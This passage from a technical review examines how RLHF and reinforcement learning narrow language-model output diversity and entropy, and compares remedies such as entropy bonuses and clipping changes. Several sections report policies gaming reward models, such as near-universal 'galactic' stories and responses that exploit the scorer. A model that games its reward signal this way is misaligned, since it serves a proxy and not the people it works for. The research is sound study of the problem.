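| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed roughly 70% to 87% of per-prompt diversity but little across-prompt diversity. The largest model lost the most per-prompt diversity and no across-prompt diversity, so a policy can answer a given prompt almost the same way every time and still answer different prompts differently. Summarization may understate the risk of similar answers across prompts, because each summary has to mention its own post, whereas a story prompt leaves the policy freer to reuse a theme.

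In their main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF slightly reduced the diversity of outputs across prompts. They described this as the first rigorous evidence of such collapse from RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the supervised model, without training it further, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This did not reduce across-prompt diversity on two of their three measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the reduction under RLHF.

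Repeated prompts were not the main cause of the narrowing, because each OPT training set contained about 60,000 posts and the planned 750 steps of 256 summaries would use each post only about three times. Kirk and colleagues did not vary the number of posts, so their results cannot show whether a smaller set would have narrowed the policy further. They found no meaningful loss of diversity in models trained to follow general instructions, but they suspect that their diversity measures, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on longer answers.

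Their comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure any diversity lost in that stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from the end of pretraining. In the Think line, supervised training on solutions from two other models removed 62% of the original diversity in meaning, and preference training then removed another 4 percentage points. In the Instruct line, which learned from more varied sources, supervised training removed 38% and preference training another 23 points.

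Both lines used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their prompts came from the same pool, but the pairs differed. The prompts alone therefore do not determine how much diversity preference training removes, which also depends on how much diversity remains when that training starts.

On creative-writing prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both lines. Yet an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In the Think line, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone counting only distinct phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

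### Templated answers within 200 steps

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed across-prompt narrowing in short runs. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories and to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model for each task. They had 12,414 story prompts and 10,000 conversations. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about half a pass through the story prompts.

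By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. These figures come from held-out prompts, so the policy had not merely memorised answers to particular prompts.

The reward model's scores kept rising while performance on outside benchmarks fell. The story benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, and the counselling benchmark fell from 3.69 to 3.37.

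Baldo and colleagues repeated the training with penalties that changed during the run. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of rollouts and looked for suspicious patterns that the reward model seemed to reward. A second model checked every rollout for these patterns, and the trainer subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one found. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew as before until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. The final benchmark scores were higher, at 60.5 for stories and 3.80 for counselling.

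The comparison also shows how wrong the reward model had become. Late in training, it scored stories from the run without penalties 1.26 points higher on average than stories from the run with them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people should prefer the story from the run without penalties about 78% of the time. But that run scored almost five points lower on the outside benchmark.

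As in the Reddit experiment, repeated prompts cannot explain the narrowing. Lack of variety among the prompts might explain it, because each run trained on a single kind of task and updates from different prompts could reinforce the same pattern. Testing this would require a run that mixes stories with other tasks but keeps the same reward model for the stories.

### Adding millions of prompts

A much larger experiment suggests that more prompts do not always help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to a set of one million, covering mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks. Their model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 overall with either set. In the larger run, performance peaked around step 3,500 and then declined.

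For tasks without a known answer, the reward model compared each response with a reference answer, the best of several sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. A score above 0.5 meant that the reward model preferred the new response. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, but the researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference answers and exploited the reward model. The responses with the highest scores exploited it most severely.

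They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million, which improved performance. Performance was worse when they kept 20% or 50% than when they kept 10%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because the larger selections also contained more prompts on which the policy could exploit the reward model, but it suggests that choosing prompts well can matter more than collecting more of them.

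Shen and colleagues found that entropy fell throughout ordinary RLHF training. When they trained on the selected prompts and began with code and mathematics, entropy was higher on creative writing and role-play, but lower on mathematics and code, than with ordinary training. Their explanation is that a reward model without a reference solution detects large differences between responses but misses subtle ones, so the policy learns crude patterns early and quickly loses variety. The new method changed both the selection and the order of the prompts, so the entropy results don't separate the effects of the two changes. Even the smallest prompt set was far larger than those used in small-scale training.

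### Other comparisons of prompt sets

The number of prompts has a clearer effect on the reward model than on the policy. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that the reward model improved more from additional prompts than from additional responses to the same prompts. The policy's performance improved quickly at first, but further data brought only marginal gains while the training reward kept rising. They recommend as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

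Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence of what people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 comparisons, and that scattering these through the training data makes the reward model overfit. InstructGPT's developers instead put all the comparisons from a prompt in the same batch and averaged them. A reward model trained on a few prompts with many ranked answers each could therefore be easy to exploit, even if its dataset contains many comparisons.

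A reward model trained on a narrow source of prompts can still generalise to other sources. Kirk and colleagues trained one on Reddit summaries, and it matched human preferences in 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of comparisons between news summaries. But these were ordinary summaries, so the results are weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual responses a policy learns to produce when it is trained to maximise the score.

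Changing the kind of prompt can affect the policy too. In *Vero* (2026), reinforcement learning without open-ended prompts made a vision-language model worse at conversation about images. Adding captioning and instruction-following prompts, scored by a language model, raised its conversation scores above their starting level. The paper attributes this improvement to the added prompts preventing a drift towards short, structured answers. However, these prompts also came with a new reward, so variety alone may not explain the improvement. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), training on prompts from the same source as the test prompts gave better results than training on synthetic ones, but the comparison measured only reward and win rate.

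Theory gives some support for using more prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on generalisation error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training samples, so four times as many samples halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, which a narrow prompt set may not do. The bound concerns reward, so a policy could generalise perfectly by that measure and still give every user the same style of answer.

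None of these experiments varies only the number of prompts and measures the effect on diversity. An experiment could do this by training on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts with the same reward model and number of steps, then measuring diversity on unseen prompts.

### How the KL penalty limits change

With the KL penalty that RLHF usually includes, the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

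Here *D* is the set of training prompts, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of how much more likely the policy makes them than the reference model does. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model uses two styles equally often, and one scores 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the ideal policy uses the higher-scoring style $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. Dropping the other style entirely raises the average score by 0.25 and adds a KL penalty of only 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy uses the higher-scoring style only about 2.7 times as often.

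A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more variety but reduce reward somewhat. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found this pattern. But when Kirk and colleagues tried penalty values from 0.01 to 1.0, stronger penalties produced less varied and generally worse summaries. The formula describes the ideal policy, which training may not reach, so their result is possible but unexplained.

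A model can also lose much of its variety while the KL divergence stays small. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model that could solve database problems in five styles mostly used one after GRPO training with the usual KL penalty. If the five styles were equally likely at first, dropping four adds at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to the KL divergence per response. Over 300 tokens, that averages about 0.005 nats per token, which could look negligible on a training log.

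The penalty also covers only the training prompts. For example, a model might be trained only on science-fiction prompts, for which the reference model uses "galactic" in half its stories. Raising that share to 99% adds at least 0.64 nats to the KL divergence. If the word's share also rises from 0.1% to 50% in stories about a village baker, the divergence on those prompts is at least 2.76 nats, but the penalty doesn't include it because the baker prompts are not in *D*.

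A more varied prompt set would include some of these cases and penalise the change. With a narrow set, updates to the shared parameters can change behaviour on other kinds of prompts without being penalised, though the objective does not imply that they will. Trainers can check for this during the run by measuring the KL divergence and the diversity of answers on those prompts.

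## Whether higher reward has to cost diversity

In most experiments so far, training made the policy more accurate and less varied at the same time. Cui and colleagues found the two changes so closely linked that a simple formula predicts accuracy from entropy. The formula fits ordinary training runs well, but other runs have reached similar or higher accuracy with little lasting loss of entropy, so higher accuracy does not seem to require that loss.

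### The entropy–reward formula

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell towards zero while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and then levelled off. The results for each model fitted the curve

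$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *R* is validation accuracy and *H* is the average token entropy on training prompts. The constant *a* sets how much accuracy the policy gains as its entropy falls. Entropy cannot go below zero, so accuracy cannot rise above *b* − *a*, the predicted ceiling.

Suppose a policy's accuracy is 20% when its entropy is 0.5 nats and 32% when its entropy is 0.3. These two measurements give *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.86. The formula then predicts 42% accuracy at 0.1 nats and a ceiling of 46%, so further training beyond that point would add at most about four points.

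Cui and colleagues tested such predictions on Qwen2.5 models by fitting the curve to the first 36 steps and predicting the next 200. The average error was about one percentage point. The curve stayed the same when they replaced GRPO with RLOO or PRIME, which calculate advantages differently. It changed when they used different training data, so a curve fitted on a large prompt set may not hold for a small one.

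The good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. At these low entropies, $e^H$ is close to 1 + *H*, so the curve is almost a straight line. Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will fit such a line, whether or not one causes the other.

### Why a short run may not escape collapse

Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 parameter updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Each round of sampling supplied at least two updates, so the first 200 updates took at most about 100 rounds.

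Stopping after 200 updates would therefore avoid only 27% of the entropy loss and give up 24% of the gain. There is no early point at which the policy has most of its accuracy and still has most of its entropy. Many small-scale runs last a few hundred steps or less, long enough to include the steepest part of the fall in entropy.

In Chen and colleagues' 20-epoch run, about half of the drop in Pass@256 came after accuracy had levelled off, so early stopping may protect success over many attempts better than it protects entropy.

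### Higher accuracy near the starting entropy

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy could rise without a lasting fall in entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy was below a target of 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising as entropy recovered, and went from 10.0% before training to 34.0%. It should have fallen back if the formula described a necessary trade-off between accuracy and entropy. The same training without the bonus reached 31.4%, with a final entropy of 0.018 nats. The two results differ by less than one problem out of 30, which is weak evidence that the bonus helps. The 24-point gain is much stronger evidence that accuracy can improve without a matching loss of entropy.

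The bonus had mixed effects on other tests. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same with the bonus (45.4%) as without it (45.0%), and Pass@64 was higher (73.8% against 71.3%). But accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was about half as high (6.3% against 12.4%).

Jin and colleagues' wider results show a similar pattern. They trained 19 versions of the model on the full problem set, with different clipping limits, numbers of updates and methods of controlling entropy. The table gives the average of their published scores, in per cent, for versions grouped by final entropy.

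| Final entropy (nats) | Versions | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics Pass@64 | LiveCodeBench accuracy | IF-Eval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 6 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 3 | 45.0 | 72.4 | 8.4 | 31.0 |
| Above 0.1 | 10 | 44.2 | 73.6 | 6.6 | 31.5 |

Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats across versions, but average mathematics accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. Versions with higher entropy had better Pass@64 in mathematics and followed instructions better, but did worse at programming. The versions also differed in other ways, so these results do not show that entropy caused the differences.

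Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy across runs, including the ten on smaller problem sets. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, +0.63 on IF-Eval and between −0.15 and +0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. With 29 independent runs, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 0.37 in either direction, so most of the mathematics results are consistent with no relationship.

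The direction can also depend on the model. Among six trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83.

The sampling temperature may explain the programming result. Jin and colleagues tested every policy at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, a high-entropy policy often samples unlikely tokens, and a single wrong token can break a program. Testing at a lower temperature would show whether the high-entropy policies were worse at programming or only more likely to sample a wrong token.

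### A description of untreated runs

Low entropy does not guarantee high accuracy, even without entropy control. When Jin and colleagues trained the Llama model with four updates per round of sampling instead of one, its final entropy was 0.038 nats rather than 0.136, but its average mathematics accuracy was 21.4% rather than 26.0%. More than half of the accuracy gap comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Still, the formula with fixed constants would predict higher accuracy at the lower entropy.

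Yu and colleagues likewise found that six training objectives ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. Among their 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. Among their 7-billion-parameter models, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy. They scored only one answer per problem, and some of the benchmarks are small, so noise could explain part of the difference between the rankings.

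Cui and colleagues' results also count against the idea that reward can rise only if entropy falls. In a later experiment, once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with KL-Cov averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for GRPO. Across different settings of their methods, they saw no relationship between the entropy maintained and performance. They also caution that their formula may not be universal, because studies with other starting models or training data found different entropy patterns.

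The formula is therefore best seen as describing how certain untreated runs develop. It can help predict when such a run will stop improving, but its ceiling does not apply once the trainer changes how the policy learns.

Adding entropy does not necessarily improve accuracy. *DyJR* (2026) reports that GRPO averaged 29.8% without an entropy bonus and 29.7% with one. The paper tested only one configuration of the bonus, but the result fits Jin and colleagues' finding that policies with very different entropies can be about equally accurate.

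### How narrowing alone can raise accuracy

Part of the link between entropy and reward comes from a real trade-off. For example, suppose a policy faces ten problems. On six of them, its most likely answer is correct and has a probability of 40%. On the other four, the correct answer has a probability of 20% and some wrong answer is more likely. The policy's average accuracy is 32%.

Now suppose training makes the policy always give its most likely answer. Accuracy rises to 60%, although the policy has not learned to solve anything new. Pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 60%, because the policy never gives the right answer to the other four problems. To raise accuracy beyond 60%, training would have to change which answer is most likely on those four.

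This simplified example shows why a reward for confidence can work without an answer key. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which the only reward is for low average token entropy. Such a reward can raise accuracy when the policy's preferred answers are mostly right, but it strengthens errors when they are mostly wrong.

The experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which use clipped training on random rewards, fit this account. On a difficult set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement after 20 epochs, while two stronger models improved steadily in the early epochs. The paper attributes the difference to whether a policy already puts most of its probability on correct solutions.

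However, the same study found that accuracy and entropy can rise together. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and no clipping, its entropy increased and its accuracy on MATH500 often improved. Shao and colleagues found no reliable improvement without clipping, so the accuracy result is disputed.

The policy can also earn a reward for confidence by leaving out uncertain steps. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues rewarded low token entropy, responses became very short at all three sampling temperatures they tried, and a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

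### Productive and harmful narrowing

Whether narrowing does harm depends on which responses lose probability. Suppose a policy can solve a problem by method A or method B, or give one of two wrong answers, and words each of these four responses in only one way. The table compares three ways the policy could narrow.

| Policy | Method A | Method B | Each wrong answer | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) |
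|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 1.37 |
| Productive narrowing | 48% | 48% | 2% | 96% | 0.86 |
| Harmful narrowing | 60% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 0.95 |
| Both | 96% | 0% | 2% | 96% | 0.20 |

Productive narrowing moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and keeps both correct methods. Harmful narrowing moves probability from one correct method to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In this example, the productive change lowers entropy more than the harmful one, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how harmful the narrowing is.

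The second and fourth policies earn the same reward, so higher reward does not require the loss of method B. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that without an entropy term, any policy that maximises expected reward must put all its probability on a single correct response. But their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the best. A policy that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same maximum reward. Methods disappear because likely answers receive larger updates.

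Yu and colleagues measured the loss of strategies by grouping correct solutions by their main strategy and checking the groupings against human judgements. They call this loss "harmful collapse" only when success over many attempts or on unfamiliar kinds of problem is also lower.

Every trained model that Yu and colleagues could assess lost some variety of strategy, with the effective number of strategies falling by 0.1% to 16.3%. Models that kept more strategies generally had higher Pass@64 on MATH500. The rank correlation was 0.81 among six models with 3 billion parameters, and the two rankings agreed exactly among five models with 7 billion. These samples are small, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

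Keeping more strategies did not reliably improve the accuracy of a single answer. The EP-GRPO objective kept the most strategies but did not have the highest accuracy at either model size. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but scored 77.2% on MATH500, compared with GRPO's 71.8%.

The loss of diversity is clearer with GTPO, which drove entropy close to zero. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% with one answer per problem, only 2.8 points below GRPO. Its Pass@64 was 85.6%, 7.4 points below GRPO and 7.2 points below the untrained model.

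### How well entropy represents diversity

Token entropy and n-gram diversity have a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Jin and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But n-gram diversity measures only differences in wording, and *DyJR* notes that entropy cannot distinguish a different way of querying a database from a rewording of the same query.

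Entropy can even be a misleading measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next token. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes positions where one token is a clear favourite but many others have tiny probabilities. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 90% and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is 1.02 nats, while an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats despite being a much closer decision. The paper instead measures the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is about 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

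High entropy can still help locate important decisions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", in passages where models checked or corrected their own work, and in rare solutions. The paper therefore proposes increasing the advantage of tokens that the policy samples at high-entropy positions.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, this method had the second-highest average mathematics accuracy of 19 versions, but entropy ended at 0.017 nats, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. One likely reason is that a larger advantage makes the chosen token more probable, which reduces uncertainty at that position. A method that uses entropy to find decisions worth reinforcing therefore does not necessarily preserve entropy.

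### Overconfidence

A policy is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a correctness reward does not train for calibration. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer the policy was sure of.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They grouped answers by confidence and measured how far confidence exceeded accuracy in the overconfident groups. This gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362, so overconfidence was already high before training and increased somewhat.

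Jin and colleagues linked overconfidence to entropy more directly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher average probabilities to tokens in its correct responses than to tokens in its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them, so the probabilities became less useful for spotting errors. A negative entropy bonus increased the overconfidence, and positive bonuses reduced it. Across the four settings they compared, overconfidence was greater when entropy collapsed further.

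Part of that relationship follows from how the quantities are measured. A policy with low token entropy gives high probabilities to most of the tokens it samples. As all these probabilities approach 1, the largest possible gap between correct and incorrect responses shrinks. Checking whether correct responses still rank above incorrect ones would better show how much useful information the policy has lost.

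Higher reward does not have to make a model's stated confidence less accurate. Ma and colleagues had the model write a confidence score after each solution and used separate rewards for the solution and the score. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about the same as with GRPO, and calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. This method makes the reported confidence more accurate, but it does not reward the policy for keeping several ways of solving a problem.

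### Which uses suffer

A narrower policy does little harm when users ask for only one answer to each question, as long as the model's preferred answers are good. Consistency may even help, for example when extracting dates from documents. Jin and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results suggest that lower entropy can also help with code when users sample at a high temperature.

Losing diversity does more harm when a user can sample many answers and check them, for example by running tests on a program. In the example with ten problems, a user with a reliable checker could solve almost all ten using the original policy, but only six using the narrowed one. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) compared several training methods at step 120 on two mathematics competitions. Pass@1 was similar for all the methods, but those that controlled entropy did better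 when the policy had more attempts.

Narrowing has a different effect on majority voting, which takes the most common of many sampled answers. With enough samples from the original policy, voting solves the same six problems that the narrowed policy solves in one attempt. Narrowing therefore makes repeated sampling unnecessary for these problems, but voting over more samples from the narrowed policy no longer helps.

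Agreement between samples also becomes a poor sign that an answer is right. Eight identical answers may only reflect the policy's collapse, even if the model would have given several conflicting answers before training. Users who rely on disagreement to decide which answers a person should check could miss errors.

Variety matters most directly in writing and brainstorming, where no single answer is correct and users may want several different suggestions. It also matters for further reinforcement learning, which needs rollouts that earn different rewards. A policy that has lost variety may therefore be a poor starting point for more training, even if it works well as a final product.

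## Remedies in the update rule and in the prompts

Trainers can counter entropy collapse by changing how each update moves the policy's probabilities, or by changing the prompts. Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of update rules and found that making fewer updates per round of sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods. The evidence on prompts is weaker, because many studies changed several things at once or did not measure entropy.

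### Fixed and adaptive entropy bonuses

A fixed entropy bonus adds α times the average token entropy to the training objective. At each position, it raises the logits of tokens with probability below $e^{-H}$ and lowers the logits of tokens with probability above it, where *H* is the entropy at that position. It does this whether or not the tokens make sense in context. For example, if one token has a probability of 90% and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the bonus lowers the first token's logit and raises the other 1,000 equally, even if only three of them could continue the sentence.

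The right strength is hard to guess. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried five coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy still fell towards zero at 0.0001, but at the other four values, the smallest of which was 0.0005, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. Yet in their preliminary runs, a coefficient of 0.005 had given better test results than 0.001.

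Another pair of runs differed only in the set of mathematics problems, with the coefficient at 0.001 in both. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. A coefficient that worked on someone else's large prompt set is therefore a poor guide to the right coefficient for a small one.

He and colleagues instead adjust the coefficient during training. If $H_k$ is the entropy at step *k* and δ is a target, the coefficient $\alpha_k$ follows the rule

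$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k<\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k+\Delta & \text{if } H_k<\delta\\ c_k-\Delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The paper sets δ to 0.2 nats and Δ to 0.005, and starts *c* at zero. Ten consecutive steps with entropy below the target raise the coefficient to 0.05, and it falls at the same rate once entropy recovers. Read literally, the formula lets *c* fall below zero while entropy is above the target, so the bonus would lower entropy when it first switched on. The paper also specifies that α is never negative, so an implementation should stop *c* at zero.

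The adaptive bonus prevented the collapse and improved test performance in a run with four updates per round of sampling. But entropy remained unstable, and He and colleagues recommend the method only with one or two updates per round.

### The upper and lower clipping limits

Suppose two tokens have positive advantages and starting probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90. With the usual ε of 0.2, the clipped objective stops increasing once the rare token's probability passes 0.012, but clipping never restricts the common token because its limit, 1.08, exceeds 1.

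Clip-Higher raises only the upper limit, typically to 0.28. The rare token's probability can then rise to 0.0128 in one round, and nothing changes for the common token. This small difference compounds over rounds, so if the rare token reaches its limit every time, its probability goes from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of the 22 it takes with the usual limit.

The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy. Suppose the common token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.93, so the combined probability of the others falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The common token's ratio is only 1.03, but the others average 0.7, which is below the lower limit of 0.8, so clipping blocks further penalties for them in that round. If the common token's probability instead falls to 0.87, the others average 1.3, and the upper limit blocks further rewards for them.

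Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effects of the two clipping limits on entropy by training with random rewards. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, so entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Some entropy collapse therefore comes from clipping itself, even without a useful reward.

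They then checked the mechanism with real rewards and the AdamW optimiser. After one shared update, they copied the model and the optimiser's state and made the next update in four ways: with neither limit, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it.

The bias depends on how concentrated the policy already is. Before training, 78% of the positions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's responses had one token with a probability of at least 90%. When Park and colleagues used a randomly initialised model, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, clipping caused no such drift.

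Removing the upper limit raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average Pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Entropy still fell, so the reward also narrows the policy. These averages come from three runs per setting. The standard deviation of MATH500 accuracy between runs was 11 points without the upper limit and 2 points with ordinary clipping, so removing the limit may make training less reliable.

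Even a moderate increase in the upper clipping limit needs tuning. He et al. found that limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed entropy collapse and improved test performance, but 0.28 made entropy rise sharply with no improvement. Jin et al. used 0.28 on another model, and entropy rose from 0.37 to 0.54 nats without much effect on accuracy.

Rounding errors can have the same effect as changing the clipping limits. Many trainers store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.031 apart, so rounding the old and new log-probabilities can shift their ratio by about 3%. Petrenko and colleagues prove that such errors make the ratio too high on average. The upper limit therefore stops raising the probability of rewarded tokens too early, and the lower limit stops lowering the probability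 of rare tokens too late.

With this rounding removed and training done in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose instead of collapsing. A collapse can therefore come from the software rather than from the prompts or the reward.

### Skipping or weakening the updates that narrow most

Clip-Cov excludes from the update a small share of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens.

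A token's contribution is its log-probability minus the mean, multiplied by its advantage. In the noble-gas example, this gives 0.04 for neon, −0.03 for argon and 1.26 for nitrogen, the rare wrong answer. Clip-Cov would therefore be most likely to skip the penalty on nitrogen, so it preserves entropy partly by leaving some unlikely errors uncorrected.

Jin and colleagues propose positive-advantage reweighting, which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, a λ of 0.3 reduces the advantage of each correct rollout from +1.73 to +0.52 and leaves that of each wrong rollout at −0.58. One version starts λ at zero, then lowers it by 0.05 after each step if entropy is below a target and raises it by 0.05 otherwise. Two other versions follow fixed schedules that raise λ to 1 by the end of training.

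*GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes whole rollouts instead. Before each update, it discards the correct rollouts that the policy was most likely to write, until the predicted change in entropy is no longer negative or no such rollouts remain. On 17,000 mathematics problems, this removed about one rollout in eight from the groups with mixed results. Qwen3-4B ended with more than five times the token entropy it had under ordinary GRPO on training prompts, and more than three times on held-out questions. Average accuracy across three model sizes and ten benchmarks was 1.55 points higher than with GRPO.

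Discarding rollouts can unbalance the advantages. If a trainer drops one of the two correct rollouts in the group above, the remaining advantages sum to −1.73. The update then lowers the probability of sampled text overall and raises the probability of unsampled text, whatever its quality. Deng and colleagues correct this by subtracting a weighted mean from the remaining advantages. Without the correction, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.8% to 0.4%. Positive-advantage reweighting creates a similar imbalance but did not break training in Jin and colleagues' runs. Neither study explains the difference.

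### Thirteen versions of one training run

Jin and colleagues tested most of these methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 17,000 problems. The table gives final entropy and average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Every run made four updates per round of sampling unless the table gives another number.

| Change to GRPO | Final entropy (nats) | Avg@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
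| None | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 |
| Two updates per round | 0.023 | 44.76 | 73.21 |
| One update per round | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 44.95 | 71.97 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05 | 72.12 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96 | 75.83 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54 | 74.43 |
| Skipping random positive tokens | 0.058 | 44.88 | 73.13 |
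| Reweighting in two stages | 0.330 | 44.85 | 72.03 |
| Reweighting by epoch | 0.052 | 45.05 | 72.14 |
| Reweighting guided by entropy | 0.187 | 45.66 | 73.19 |

Clip-Higher ended with 30 times the entropy of ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy was only one point lower. Accuracy had a spread of 2.6 points and each version was run only once, so the ranking is weak evidence of which version is more accurate.

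The methods differ somewhat more clearly on pass@64, which every change raised by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Clip-Cov's gain over ordinary GRPO also holds on the larger benchmarks, where it solved 25 more problems on MATH500 and 19 more on Minerva.

However, Clip-Cov has no clear advantage over making one update per round. It solved three more AIME problems but ten fewer on MATH500 and Minerva combined. AIME problems count heavily in the average because each exam has only 30. The one-update run changed the model's parameters only a quarter as many times, so its higher entropy may partly reflect less training. The extra updates raised accuracy on the test benchmarks by less than one point.

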